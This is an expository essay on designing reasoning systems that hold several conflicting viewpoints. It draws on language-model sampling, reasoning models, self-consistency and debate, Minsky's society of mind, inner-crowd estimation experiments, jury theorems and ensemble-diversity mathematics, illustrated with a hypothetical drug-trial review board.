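# Conflicting internal viewpoints as a design choice for reasoning systems

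## What does it mean for one reasoner to hold several viewpoints?

Internal pluralism is a design for reasoning systems in which one reasoner deliberately maintains several conflicting viewpoints before it answers or acts. A viewpoint here is any stance on a question, whether a hypothesis, an approach to a problem or a set of values, that can conflict with another stance in the same system. The alternative design settles on one line of thought and follows it to the end.

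The idea that one reasoner can hold several viewpoints predates large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described intelligence as the product of many interacting agents, a "society of mind". Most current work concerns large language models, and what it could mean for such a model to hold two viewpoints at once depends on how it produces text.

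### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes in the user's question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The text the model can use at each step is its context. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs*, a chapter of an online course, compares the maximum context length to the size of a working memory.

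The software that picks each token can do so at random. Suppose the text so far ends with "The board should", and the model gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "reject" 40%. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "approve" every time, but if it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it will write "reject" in four runs out of ten. Each later token depends on all the earlier ones, so this choice can change the rest of the answer.

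Developers can turn the amount of chance up or down with a setting called temperature, which the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, cover along with other ways of choosing tokens. In the standard form, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 0.5 the 60:40 split above becomes roughly 69:31, and at τ = 2 it becomes roughly 55:45. As τ approaches zero the likeliest token always wins. (In practice not quite always. The notes point out that in large commercial systems, small rounding differences in the arithmetic can change the probabilities, and with them the text.)

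A sample is one complete answer drawn at random from a model. Two samples answering the same question can differ in wording or conclusion because of the draw, even when the model hasn't changed. That variation alone does not amount to a difference of viewpoint, though a sample may express a viewpoint and give reasons for it.

### Reasoning traces and reasoning models

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In 2022 researchers obtained such traces by prompting a model with a few worked examples, such as a sum about cars in a parking lot with every step written out. The model then continued in the same style.

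Writing the steps down lets a model feed a result from a late layer back into an early one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this requires text. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves up the stack but not back down. A late result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out and reads it in again at the next step. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written trace.

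A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long trace before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which made the approach popular. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and explained in detail how it built the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

The recipe uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs that earn a reward become more likely. DeepSeek started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions or to imitate worked reasoning, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model wrote sixteen attempts, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the final answer between another. A program gave each attempt a reward *r* for a correct answer in the right format. The training algorithm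 then compared each attempt with its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four out of sixteen attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen attempts fail, or all succeed, the rewards are identical and comparing them provides no training signal.

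DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Nobody graded its reasoning, but its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent at one point in training. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built the successor, R1, by adding more training stages, the first of which used several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. In July 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases.

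When a trace reads like two people disagreeing, the model's underlying computation may or may not contain anything that corresponds to the two. Korbak and colleagues call traces incomplete representations of the reasoning process, and Raschka warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) treats the scientific interpretation as far from settled. How much of the work the model does in its trace also depends on the architecture. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a press report that OpenAI built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model compute more before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

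### Four ways to have several viewpoints

Suppose a hospital's review board asks a model whether to approve a trial of a new drug for a fatal muscle disease that has no other treatment. In an earlier study, forty patients took the drug. Twelve improved markedly and two died of liver failure. Considering the board's question from "multiple perspectives" can mean at least four different things.

The simplest method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The board's software draws forty samples, finds that twenty-six recommend approval and fourteen recommend rejection, and returns "approve". Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, named this procedure self-consistency and described it as a kind of "self-ensemble", an ensemble being a set of predictors whose outputs are combined into one. Each sample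 is generated without access to the others. The software counts only the final answers and ignores the reasons, so a sample that rejected the trial because of the liver deaths counts as much as one that misread the dose. The method also needs answers that a program can match with one another. "Approve, with weekly liver tests" is a different answer from "approve", and if every sample attaches its own conditions, there may be no majority.

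In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model, each a running copy with its own context, read one another's answers and reply. For example, three instances might each write a recommendation. The software then pastes the other two recommendations into each instance's context, asks for a revised answer, and repeats this for a few rounds. Each instance now sees the others' reasons. An instance that overlooked the liver deaths will find them in another's answer, but one that had accounted for them correctly may switch to the other two's answer. Running several instances does not by itself produce several viewpoints. Raschka mentions a setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that divides work among four subagents to finish faster, which need not involve any disagreement.

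The conflict can also take place inside a single reasoning trace. A model might note that two deaths in forty is a rate of 5%, which no board would normally accept. It might then write "But wait" and point out that these patients will die without treatment, then question that point because the two who died may have been the least ill. A voice is a stretch of text that reads as one viewpoint. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) call a trace that reads like a conversation between voices a "society of thought". Readers identify voices from the text, and the model need not have a separate component for each one. Kim and colleagues used a second language model to estimate how many perspectives a trace contained and assign every token to one of them.

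Finally, a system might have a standing plurality of values. Here the viewpoints are lasting commitments, such as to the patient's right to choose, to avoiding harm, and to learning something that will help later patients. They show up in what the system does across many decisions and need not appear as dialogue. The same commitments conflict when the board asks about approval, when the system drafts the consent form, and when a third patient dies and the system has to recommend whether to stop enrolment. Unlike samples, debates and traces, which end when the answer arrives, these commitments carry over to the next question.

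A mixed training signal differs from this last arrangement, though the two are easy to confuse. In the later training of R1, DeepSeek used one reward model (a network that scores answers) for helpfulness and another for safety. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure, each general query belonged to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and only the corresponding model scored the answer. Both standards therefore shaped the system, but they were never applied to the same answer. We can't tell from the procedure alone whether this leaves a model with two sets of values or one blended set.

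A persona differs from a viewpoint in that it is a character or role that a model adopts because of a prompt or its training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text in which real and fictional people appear, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users then talk. Asking a model to answer as a cautious toxicologist evokes a persona, which will probably come with a viewpoint. But a single persona can hold conflicting viewpoints about the trial, and different personas, such as a toxicologist and a patients' advocate, can agree to approve it.

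Dialogue within one trace and a lasting plurality of values fit the definition of internal pluralism most directly. Debate fits if the whole group of instances counts as the reasoner. Voting fits only loosely, since no sample has to consider any stance but its own. However, voting is simple and takes little compute, so more elaborate arrangements are justified only if they improve on it.

### What the viewpoints disagree about, and what they share

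Disagreements can be about facts or values. Whether the drug caused the two liver failures is a question of fact, and more data could settle it. How large a risk a dying patient may choose to run is a question of value, and two people who agree on every number can still answer it differently. When the model's viewpoints vote on the cause of the deaths, the majority can be right or wrong, but a count of twenty-six to fourteen on the acceptable risk mainly records how often the model produces each stance. The distinction also affects training, because the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models relies on answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and no program can mark the board's decision. Real questions usually mix facts and values, and an argument that seems to be about values may in fact rest on a different assumed death rate.

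A second distinction is whether people design the multiple viewpoints or the viewpoints emerge in training without being a training target. In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write their reasoning as a dialogue among several agents within one trace, and let the designer choose the agents, their surroundings and the rules of their interaction. In R1-Zero, second thoughts and alternative approaches emerged without being a training target. R1 falls between the two, since its training included conversational examples that pushed it towards that style. Researchers also use different criteria for dialogue. Shu and colleagues have in mind an exchange between distinct agents, so they treat the ordinary traces of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as the kind of monologue their method is meant to replace. Kim and colleagues look for signs of conversation in traces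 from the same model, counting behaviours such as posing a question and answering it, or setting two views against each other.

The third distinction is what the viewpoints share. Two viewpoints may share weights (the numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned), context, both, or neither. Forty samples from one model share their weights and the board's question, but no sample's context includes another's text. Instances in a debate can run on different models, and the software can give each one different documents. Voices in one trace share both the weights and all the text so far.

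The voices in a single reasoning trace share one context and one model, which limits what a dialogue between them can do. On a human review board, the toxicologist may have read a report on liver damage that the statistician has never seen, and much of the meeting's value may come from her mentioning it. In a trace, a report in the context is available to every voice. Without the report, a passage written in the manner of a toxicologist can draw only on what the model learned in training, which is equally available to the passages around it. The voices can still differ in what they notice and how much weight they give it. But they can't form their judgements separately, because the first voice's case is already in the context when the second begins and affects the probability of every word that follows, whereas a second sample starts from the question alone.

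A dialogue between viewpoints that share the same evidence can still be useful. People often overlook things in documents they have read, and rereading with a different question in mind can reveal them. But dialogue within a trace and debate between separately informed instances could help for different reasons, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Anyone deciding whether to build a reasoner this way would want to know whether considering several viewpoints produces better answers than using the same computation on a single line of thought. They would also want to know how holding conflicting viewpoints affects the system's values and the people who have to oversee it. A model that can see both sides of the drug trial might be harder to talk into a reckless approval. It might also approve one day and refuse the next, and leave the board with a reasoning trace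 that contains support for either decision.

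## Why would a mind be built from parts that disagree?

Minsky's argument begins with a problem about explanation. If someone explained a person's skill at chess by saying that a smaller chess player sits inside the head, we would still need an explanation of the smaller player. So Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, set out to explain intelligence by means of parts that have none. He called these parts agents. (AI companies now use the word for something quite different, a system that carries out whole tasks for a user.)

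Minsky's main example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder switches on another called Add, which switches on Find, Get and Put. Get relies on Move and Grasp. No single agent can build a tower alone. Builder only turns other agents on and off, and the skill comes from how the agents are connected. In the late 1960s Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT had written a working Builder for a robot with a mechanical hand and a television camera. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. When the vision programs worked badly, the team added others that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check whether the blocks were where they appeared to be.

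### What happens when Minsky's agents conflict

Children also like knocking towers down, so Minsky added an agent called Wrecker. At some point Wrecker is ready to smash the tower while Builder would still make it taller. Both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with other agents such as Play-with-Dolls. These in turn work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

Minsky assumed that conflicts tend to move upwards through this hierarchy. While Builder and Wrecker are deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks gets nothing done and loses strength against its rivals. If the deadlock continues, Play weakens too, and the child goes off to find something to eat. Under what Minsky called the principle of noncompromise, the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes among its competitors. The agents are too simple to bargain, and Minsky warned against comparing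 them closely with people in a community. He allowed, though, that larger groups of agents might learn to negotiate, so that Wrecker, for example, might wait for one more block in return for a louder crash.

The same principle can deal with conflicting evidence. Young children often believe that pouring water into a taller, thinner glass produces more water. In *Papert's Principle*, an excerpt from the book, Minsky described an agent that compares appearances. It reports "more" when the water looks taller and "less" when it looks thinner. When the water looks both taller and thinner, the agent reports nothing, which leaves the decision to other agents, such as one that has registered that nobody added water.

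Minsky's account only partly supports internal pluralism. He gives good reasons to think that complex abilities can come from specialised parts, and that a system of such parts needs a way to stop conflicts from paralysing it. But his agents don't have opinions. Builder and Wrecker disagree only in that they would do different things to the same tower. The robot's camera and fingertips could give conflicting readings, and the robot was better off with both because each measured something the other could miss. This supports having different instruments much more strongly than it supports having two complete and opposed views of the same evidence.

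The principle of noncompromise counts against lasting disagreement, because any part of the mind that can't settle its disputes loses control. Minsky also thought that one function of the self is to keep people from changing their minds too quickly, because otherwise they could never rely on their own plans. He comes closest to internal pluralism when he says an agency that has lost control can keep working in the background, ready for a later opportunity. In the drug trial, the part of a system that had argued for rejection might keep looking for signs of liver damage after the board approved the trial. The idea is attractive, but Minsky offered it as a picture of how minds might work and did not test whether it leads to better judgements. The robot shows that many simple programs can stack blocks, but it has little bearing on whether those programs should disagree.

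### Reasoning as a tool for argument

A more direct case for disagreement comes from psychology. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber propose that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. Their theory is meant to explain why reasoning, usually regarded as a way to improve knowledge and decisions, often leads to distorted beliefs and poor choices, as a lot of evidence shows.

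Persuading someone and judging an argument call for different standards. Someone who wants to persuade looks for reasons on their own side and can start with a weak one, because they can offer a better one if the listener objects. The listener has to be more demanding, or anyone could mislead them. When a person reasons alone, they apply the lenient standard without the strict one and pile up reasons for what they already believed. In a dispute, each side scrutinizes the other's biased arguments. The bias can even save work. If one member of the hospital's board looks hard for benefits of the drug and another looks hard for harms, neither has to do both jobs well.

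In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants answered reasoning problems and gave their arguments. They then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their original answer had been wrong. This result matters for anyone designing a single reasoner because it shows that people could find flaws in their own reasoning once they believed that someone else had written it.

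Evans (2011) criticized the theory in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*. He accepted that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument, but he held that humans then came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions. If he is right, solitary reasoning is a real ability, and its failures need not mean that people are using reasoning for the wrong purpose. The evolutionary question matters less to a designer than the difference in standards, which could exist whatever its origin. A machine without that difference would gain less from a dispute.

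A second problem is that people can judge others' views too strictly. *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) reports four studies in which pairs of people estimated quantities. People gave too little weight to their partner's estimates, especially those far from their own, which are the most likely to contain something new. Pairs became more accurate when they had to discuss the question and settle on a joint estimate. So each side may need a reason to reach an agreement as well as a chance to hear the other.

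Mercier and Sperber (2019) wrote that people are good at arguing but bad at thinking about argument in the abstract, and consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. They added that if their theory is correct, scientists should eventually accept some version of it through argument.

### A second guess from the same person

Mercier and Sperber's argument concerns disputes between people. Psychologists have separately tested whether one person can supply both viewpoints, using numerical estimates, which are easy to score.

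In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions such as "What percent of the world's airports are in the United States?" They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess at each answer, which some participants gave immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven (*Measuring the crowd within again*, 2014), after publicly registering their methods and analysis. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the guesses and the truth, so lower is better.

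| Experiment | Time of second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original | Three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication | Immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication | Three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row the second guess is worse than the first, but the average is more accurate than either. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel. About 32% of the world's airports were in the United States at the time of the replication, so someone who guesses 40% and then 22% is off by 8 points and then by 10, but their average of 31% is off by only 1.

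With an immediate second guess, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by about 8% in both experiments. The value of waiting is less certain. In the original experiment a three-week delay roughly doubled the improvement, to 18%. In the replication the figure was 10%, and the gain over the first guess was not significantly larger than without a delay. (The gain over the second guess was.)

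A much larger dataset comes from a Dutch casino chain, which ran a competition in three successive years to guess how many objects were in a giant champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Many customers entered more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. They calculated how many different people's guesses one would have to average to match the accuracy of one person's averaged guesses. The result was between 1.4 and 1.7 people for five guesses, and between 1.6 and 2.0 for ten. Some of the benefit came from learning, since later guesses tended to be better. After removing this effect by shuffling the order of the guesses, they estimated that averaging even an unlimited number of guesses by one person would be only as accurate as averaging guesses from about one and a half people.

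The limit exists because only part of a person's error changes from guess to guess. Someone who underestimates how tightly small objects pack will do so every time, and no amount of averaging their own guesses will remove that. In the casino data, these personal biases varied about twice as much as the random noise in an individual's guesses. (How the size of the benefit depends on such shared errors is a matter for the mathematics of averaging.)

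Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18% when players submitted them at the same time, and by about 30% when they submitted them more than five weeks apart. The correlation between the guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5. But players chose when to guess and could talk to one another between guesses, so this is weaker evidence about delay than a controlled experiment would be.

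### Telling people to contradict themselves

If a second guess helps because it differs from the first, perhaps people should try to make it differ. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) calls this dialectical bootstrapping. In the study, 101 students in Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then simply guessed again. The others had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate on that basis.

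Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the error by 0.3% for those who simply guessed again and by 4.1% for those who argued against themselves. Averaging a student's first estimate with a random other student's would have reduced it by 7.1%. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second opinion formed by arguing against oneself is worth about half of someone else's opinion. Of the 50 students who argued against themselves, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

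In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), White and Antonakis found a problem with the comparison. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated each student's improvement on every question and then taken the median. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the dialectical group. A repeated answer gives zero improvement, and there were enough of them to make the median zero for 29 of the 51 students who just guessed again. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging. By this measure, the error in both groups fell by 5.1 years, from about 131 years to about 126.

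Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people really are reluctant to change their answers, and that the method exists to overcome this reluctance. But they conceded that its advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. I think this makes the original result look fragile. The instruction made people change their answers, but it is much less clear whether it brought them closer to the truth than guessing again would have.

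In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić later asked people to make their second estimate from the viewpoint of someone they often disagree with. In five preregistered experiments with 6,425 people, this strategy produced more accurate estimates than an ordinary second guess or taking the viewpoint of someone they often agree with. A reanalysis that allowed more fully for random variation, including between questions, then found no benefit. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports three more preregistered experiments, with 2,884 people, that may explain the conflicting results. It found that taking a disagreeing viewpoint improves accuracy on hard questions but reduces it on easier ones.

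This makes sense if the instruction mainly pushes people a long way from their first answer. In the airports example, someone who first guesses 5% and then, in the role of an opponent, 50% has an average of 27.5%, which is a large improvement. But someone who starts nearly right at 32% and then says 60% ends up further off, at 46%. *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, a 2020 poster by van de Calseyde and Efendić, reported that the method also does much worse when the true answer is close to 0% or 100%. In those cases, the second guess has little room to land on the far side of the truth.

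*From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a further reanalysis, is less favourable to both instructions. It compares the error of a whole crowd's first and second estimates. Dialectical instructions made the crowd less accurate on average, while the disagreeing viewpoint reduced error on some questions and increased it on others, with no overall improvement. Averaging one person's two guesses could still help, but the result suggests that the contrary opinion is often not very good in itself. Self-contradiction would then be most useful to a reasoner that can tell when its first answer is likely to be poor.

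### Real and assigned dissent

In these experiments, people argued against themselves because the experimenters told them to. Committees do something similar when they appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to oppose the majority whatever their own view. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared groups facing such an advocate with groups facing a person who really held the minority view. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate.

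Acted dissent was weaker than real dissent in the study, possibly because a real dissenter may persist after the first good reply, whereas an advocate can stop once they've done their duty. Listeners may also discount objections that they know come with the role. The study measured the solutions people came up with, not whether a group reached the correct answer to a factual question. Its findings are also compatible with acted dissent being better than none.

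Invented opponents can have some effect even on the person who invents them. Minsky described keeping himself awake over a dull problem by imagining that a rival, whom he called Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This worked even though Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* provides some evidence that the challenge needn't come from a human, and its finding fits the pattern in which disagreement helps most when the first answer was bad.

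### What carries over to other reasoners

The exact numbers from these experiments are specific to students and casino customers, but the explanation is more general. Any reasoner's errors may include a part that varies between attempts and a part that repeats. A second opinion from the same source helps reduce the varying part but does little about the repeated part, so it is usually less useful than an equally good opinion from a source with different biases.

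A person who guesses twice in a row remembers the first guess, and may need weeks to forget it. Separate samples from a language model aren't influenced by each other, but they still share whatever errors the model learned in training, much as a person who misjudges something can make the same mistake a month later.

The results on dissent are harder to apply to models. A model instructed to attack its own conclusion looks more like a devil's advocate than a real dissenter. If assigned dissent is weak because human listeners discount it, a model might not have that problem, but it probably would if the cause is that the advocate has no independent reason to object.

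Finally, most of these experiments combined numbers, and many decisions have no numbers to average. The hospital's board can't take the midpoint between approving the trial and rejecting it, but it can count votes or weigh the reasons on each side. The averaging experiments provide little evidence of how well one person can weigh reasons. However, some people rejected their own arguments when these were disguised, which suggests that a person can sometimes weigh reasons better than they usually do.

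## When does combining different answers reduce error?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, a majority vote is more reliable than an individual voter. His jury theorem is still the usual starting point for arguments that groups judge better than individuals.

### Majority votes

Suppose nine toxicologists advise the hospital's board by voting on whether the drug caused the two liver failures. Each has a 0.6 probability of being right, and whether one of them is right makes no difference to the others' chances. The vote comes out right if at least five of the nine are right. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

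C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of nine. Adding the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives 0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733. So the majority is right about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single voter. Three such voters would reach 65%, and 101 would reach about 98%. In general, if voters are independent and share the same probability of being right, and it is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows and approaches certainty.

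By the same arithmetic, majority voting increases error when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each toxicologist has only a 0.4 probability of being right, the majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. On a question that misleads most people, picking one voter at random would be more accurate than taking the majority's answer.

The theorem also applies only when there is a correct answer, and there may not be one when the board asks how much risk is acceptable. Majority answers to several linked questions can also contradict one another. It also matters that the voters are equally good. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two colleagues who are right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the colleagues sometimes outvote the expert.

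Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Voters who never speak to one another can still be misled by the same thing, so secret ballots don't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room as common causes of error.

Suppose two thirds of the toxicologists' questions are easy, and each toxicologist answers them correctly with probability 0.8. The other third are misleading, and each toxicologist answers them correctly with probability 0.2. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right on 98% of the easy questions and 2% of the misleading ones, or 66% overall instead of 73%. Adding more voters can't raise this above 67%, the share of questions that are easy.

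Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem for voters influenced by common causes, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". It assumes that voters are independent once the common causes are fixed. It also assumes that questions voters are likely to get right are at least as common as questions they are equally likely to get wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, but its reliability levels off below certainty if some questions are misleading.

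As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, when people share their sources, each draws on a wider range, but they also become more alike. A good discussion before a vote can therefore make every voter more competent but their votes less independent.

### Averages and spread

For numerical estimates there is an exact result that needs no assumption about independence. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for ensembles of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numbers:

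squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread, also called the ambiguity, is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 8, 11 and 17. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 49, which average 18. The mean guess is 12, and the squared distances from it are 16, 1 and 25, so the spread is 14. The squared error of the mean guess is 4, which equals the average squared error minus the spread (18 − 14).

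This always works because each guess's error is its difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, but the cross terms cancel when added across all the guesses, because differences from a mean add up to zero.

Since the spread can't be negative, the average is never worse than a typical member of the group. It can still be worse than the best member, as it is in this example, where the person who guessed 11 had a squared error of only 1. If the group had known in advance who that person was, it would have done better to ignore the other two.

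More disagreement reduces a group's error only when the spread increases by more than the average squared error does. Suppose the third person guesses 29 instead of 17. The spread rises from 14 to 86, but the average squared error rises from 18 to 122, so the squared error of the mean rises from 4 to 36.

Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to approximate a simple function from 200 examples. To make the networks disagree, they hid a different set of 40 examples from each one, but this left each network with less to learn from. On average, the ensemble did about as well as when every network saw all the examples. In other versions of the experiment, hiding examples could help or hurt. Krogh and Vedelsby also showed that a network can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the others, that its best weight in the average is zero.

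The formula also gives a minimum for the error when nobody knows the truth. The average squared error can never be smaller than the spread, which can be calculated from the guesses alone. If the guesses are 8, 11 and 17, for example, their average squared error is at least 14. Strong disagreement is therefore a reliable sign that some of the answers are bad, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are good, since everyone may be making the same mistake.

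### How shared errors limit the gain

Error correlation, the degree to which predictors make the same mistakes, determines how much a larger group can help. Suppose M predictors each have errors with variance s², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/M)

The formula comes from adding up the contributions of all M² pairings of the predictors and dividing by M². Each of the M pairings of a predictor with itself contributes s², and each of the other M(M − 1) pairings contributes r × s². As M grows, the first part of the formula stays the same and the second part shrinks towards zero.

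With r = 0.5 and nine predictors, the variance is about 0.56 × s², the same as for 1.8 independent predictors. The table shows the equivalent number of independent predictors at different correlations.

| Error correlation | 3 predictors | 9 predictors | 100 predictors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

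If a share r of the error variance repeats in every guess, averaging unlimited guesses is only as accurate as averaging 1/r independent ones. In the casino data, the variance of personal biases was about twice that of the random noise in each person's guesses. About two thirds of the variance therefore repeats every time a person guesses, which makes r about 2/3 and the limit about 1.5. This matches van Dolder and van den Assem's estimate that unlimited guesses by one person are worth about as much as one guess each from one and a half people.

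The formula also shows why a worse predictor can be the better addition. If one predictor has a variance of 1, adding another that is just as good, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first one's, reduces the variance of the average to 0.95. Adding an independent predictor with twice the variance reduces it to 0.75. The correlation between models' errors therefore matters a great deal in a system built from language models, and researchers can measure it. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every predictor makes in the same direction every time, because such an error isn't part of the variance.

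### Why votes behave differently from averages

In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea behind the ambiguity decomposition to many other error measures. For each of these, the ensemble's expected error splits exactly into bias, variance and a diversity term. But they found no such split when an answer counts only as right or wrong, as it does in a vote. In that case, the effect of diversity depends on how the correct answers are distributed. They concluded that designers should balance diversity against bias and variance rather than maximise it.

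The accuracy of a majority vote can depend heavily on where the voters disagree. Suppose three people answer ten yes-or-no questions and each gets six right. If they all get the same six right, the majority also gets six right. If exactly two of them are right on each of nine questions and nobody is right on the tenth, the majority gets nine right. If all three are right on four questions and exactly one is right on each of the other six, the majority gets only four right.

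The last two groups both disagree a lot, and their members are equally accurate. Whenever one of the three voters dissents, the majority overrules a mistake in the first group and the right answer in the second. When answers differ, averaging them always gives a smaller error than the typical member's, but voting may not.

### When one good answer is enough

Votes and averages include the bad answers along with the good ones, but a group that can recognise a good answer can use it and discard the rest. If nine toxicologists each independently have a 0.4 probability of being right, their majority is right 27% of the time, but at least one of them is right 99% of the time. So if they could reliably recognise the right answer once somebody proposed it, the group would be right 99% of the time.

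Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied groups that work in this way. Their slogan was "diversity trumps ability". In their model each possible solution has a value, and only one has the highest value. A problem solver starts at some solution, searches for better ones, and stops somewhere. The theorem has these premises:

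- All solvers agree about how good each solution is. They never move to a worse one, and running the same solver twice achieves no more than running it once.
- Every solver is imperfect, in that there is at least one starting point from which it fails to reach the best solution.
- Wherever the group is, short of the best solution, at least one available solver will move on.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
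- A group can get stuck only where every one of its members is stuck. Members might take turns, for example, each starting where the last one stopped.

Hong and Page compared two groups of the same size. One consists of the best solvers from a large pool drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and the other is drawn at random. They proved that, with probability one, there are pool and group sizes for which the random group does better. A large enough random group contains every type of solver it needs, so it always finds the best solution. If the pool is large enough, the group of best solvers contains only copies of the single best one, which all get stuck in the same place.

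In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) gives a small example that meets the premises, with four solutions, a to d. Each row shows where the three solvers stop.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and the others reach about 0.69. But any number of copies of Solver 1 will get stuck at b. If Solver 2 joins, it moves from b to c, and Solver 1 can then reach the best solution.

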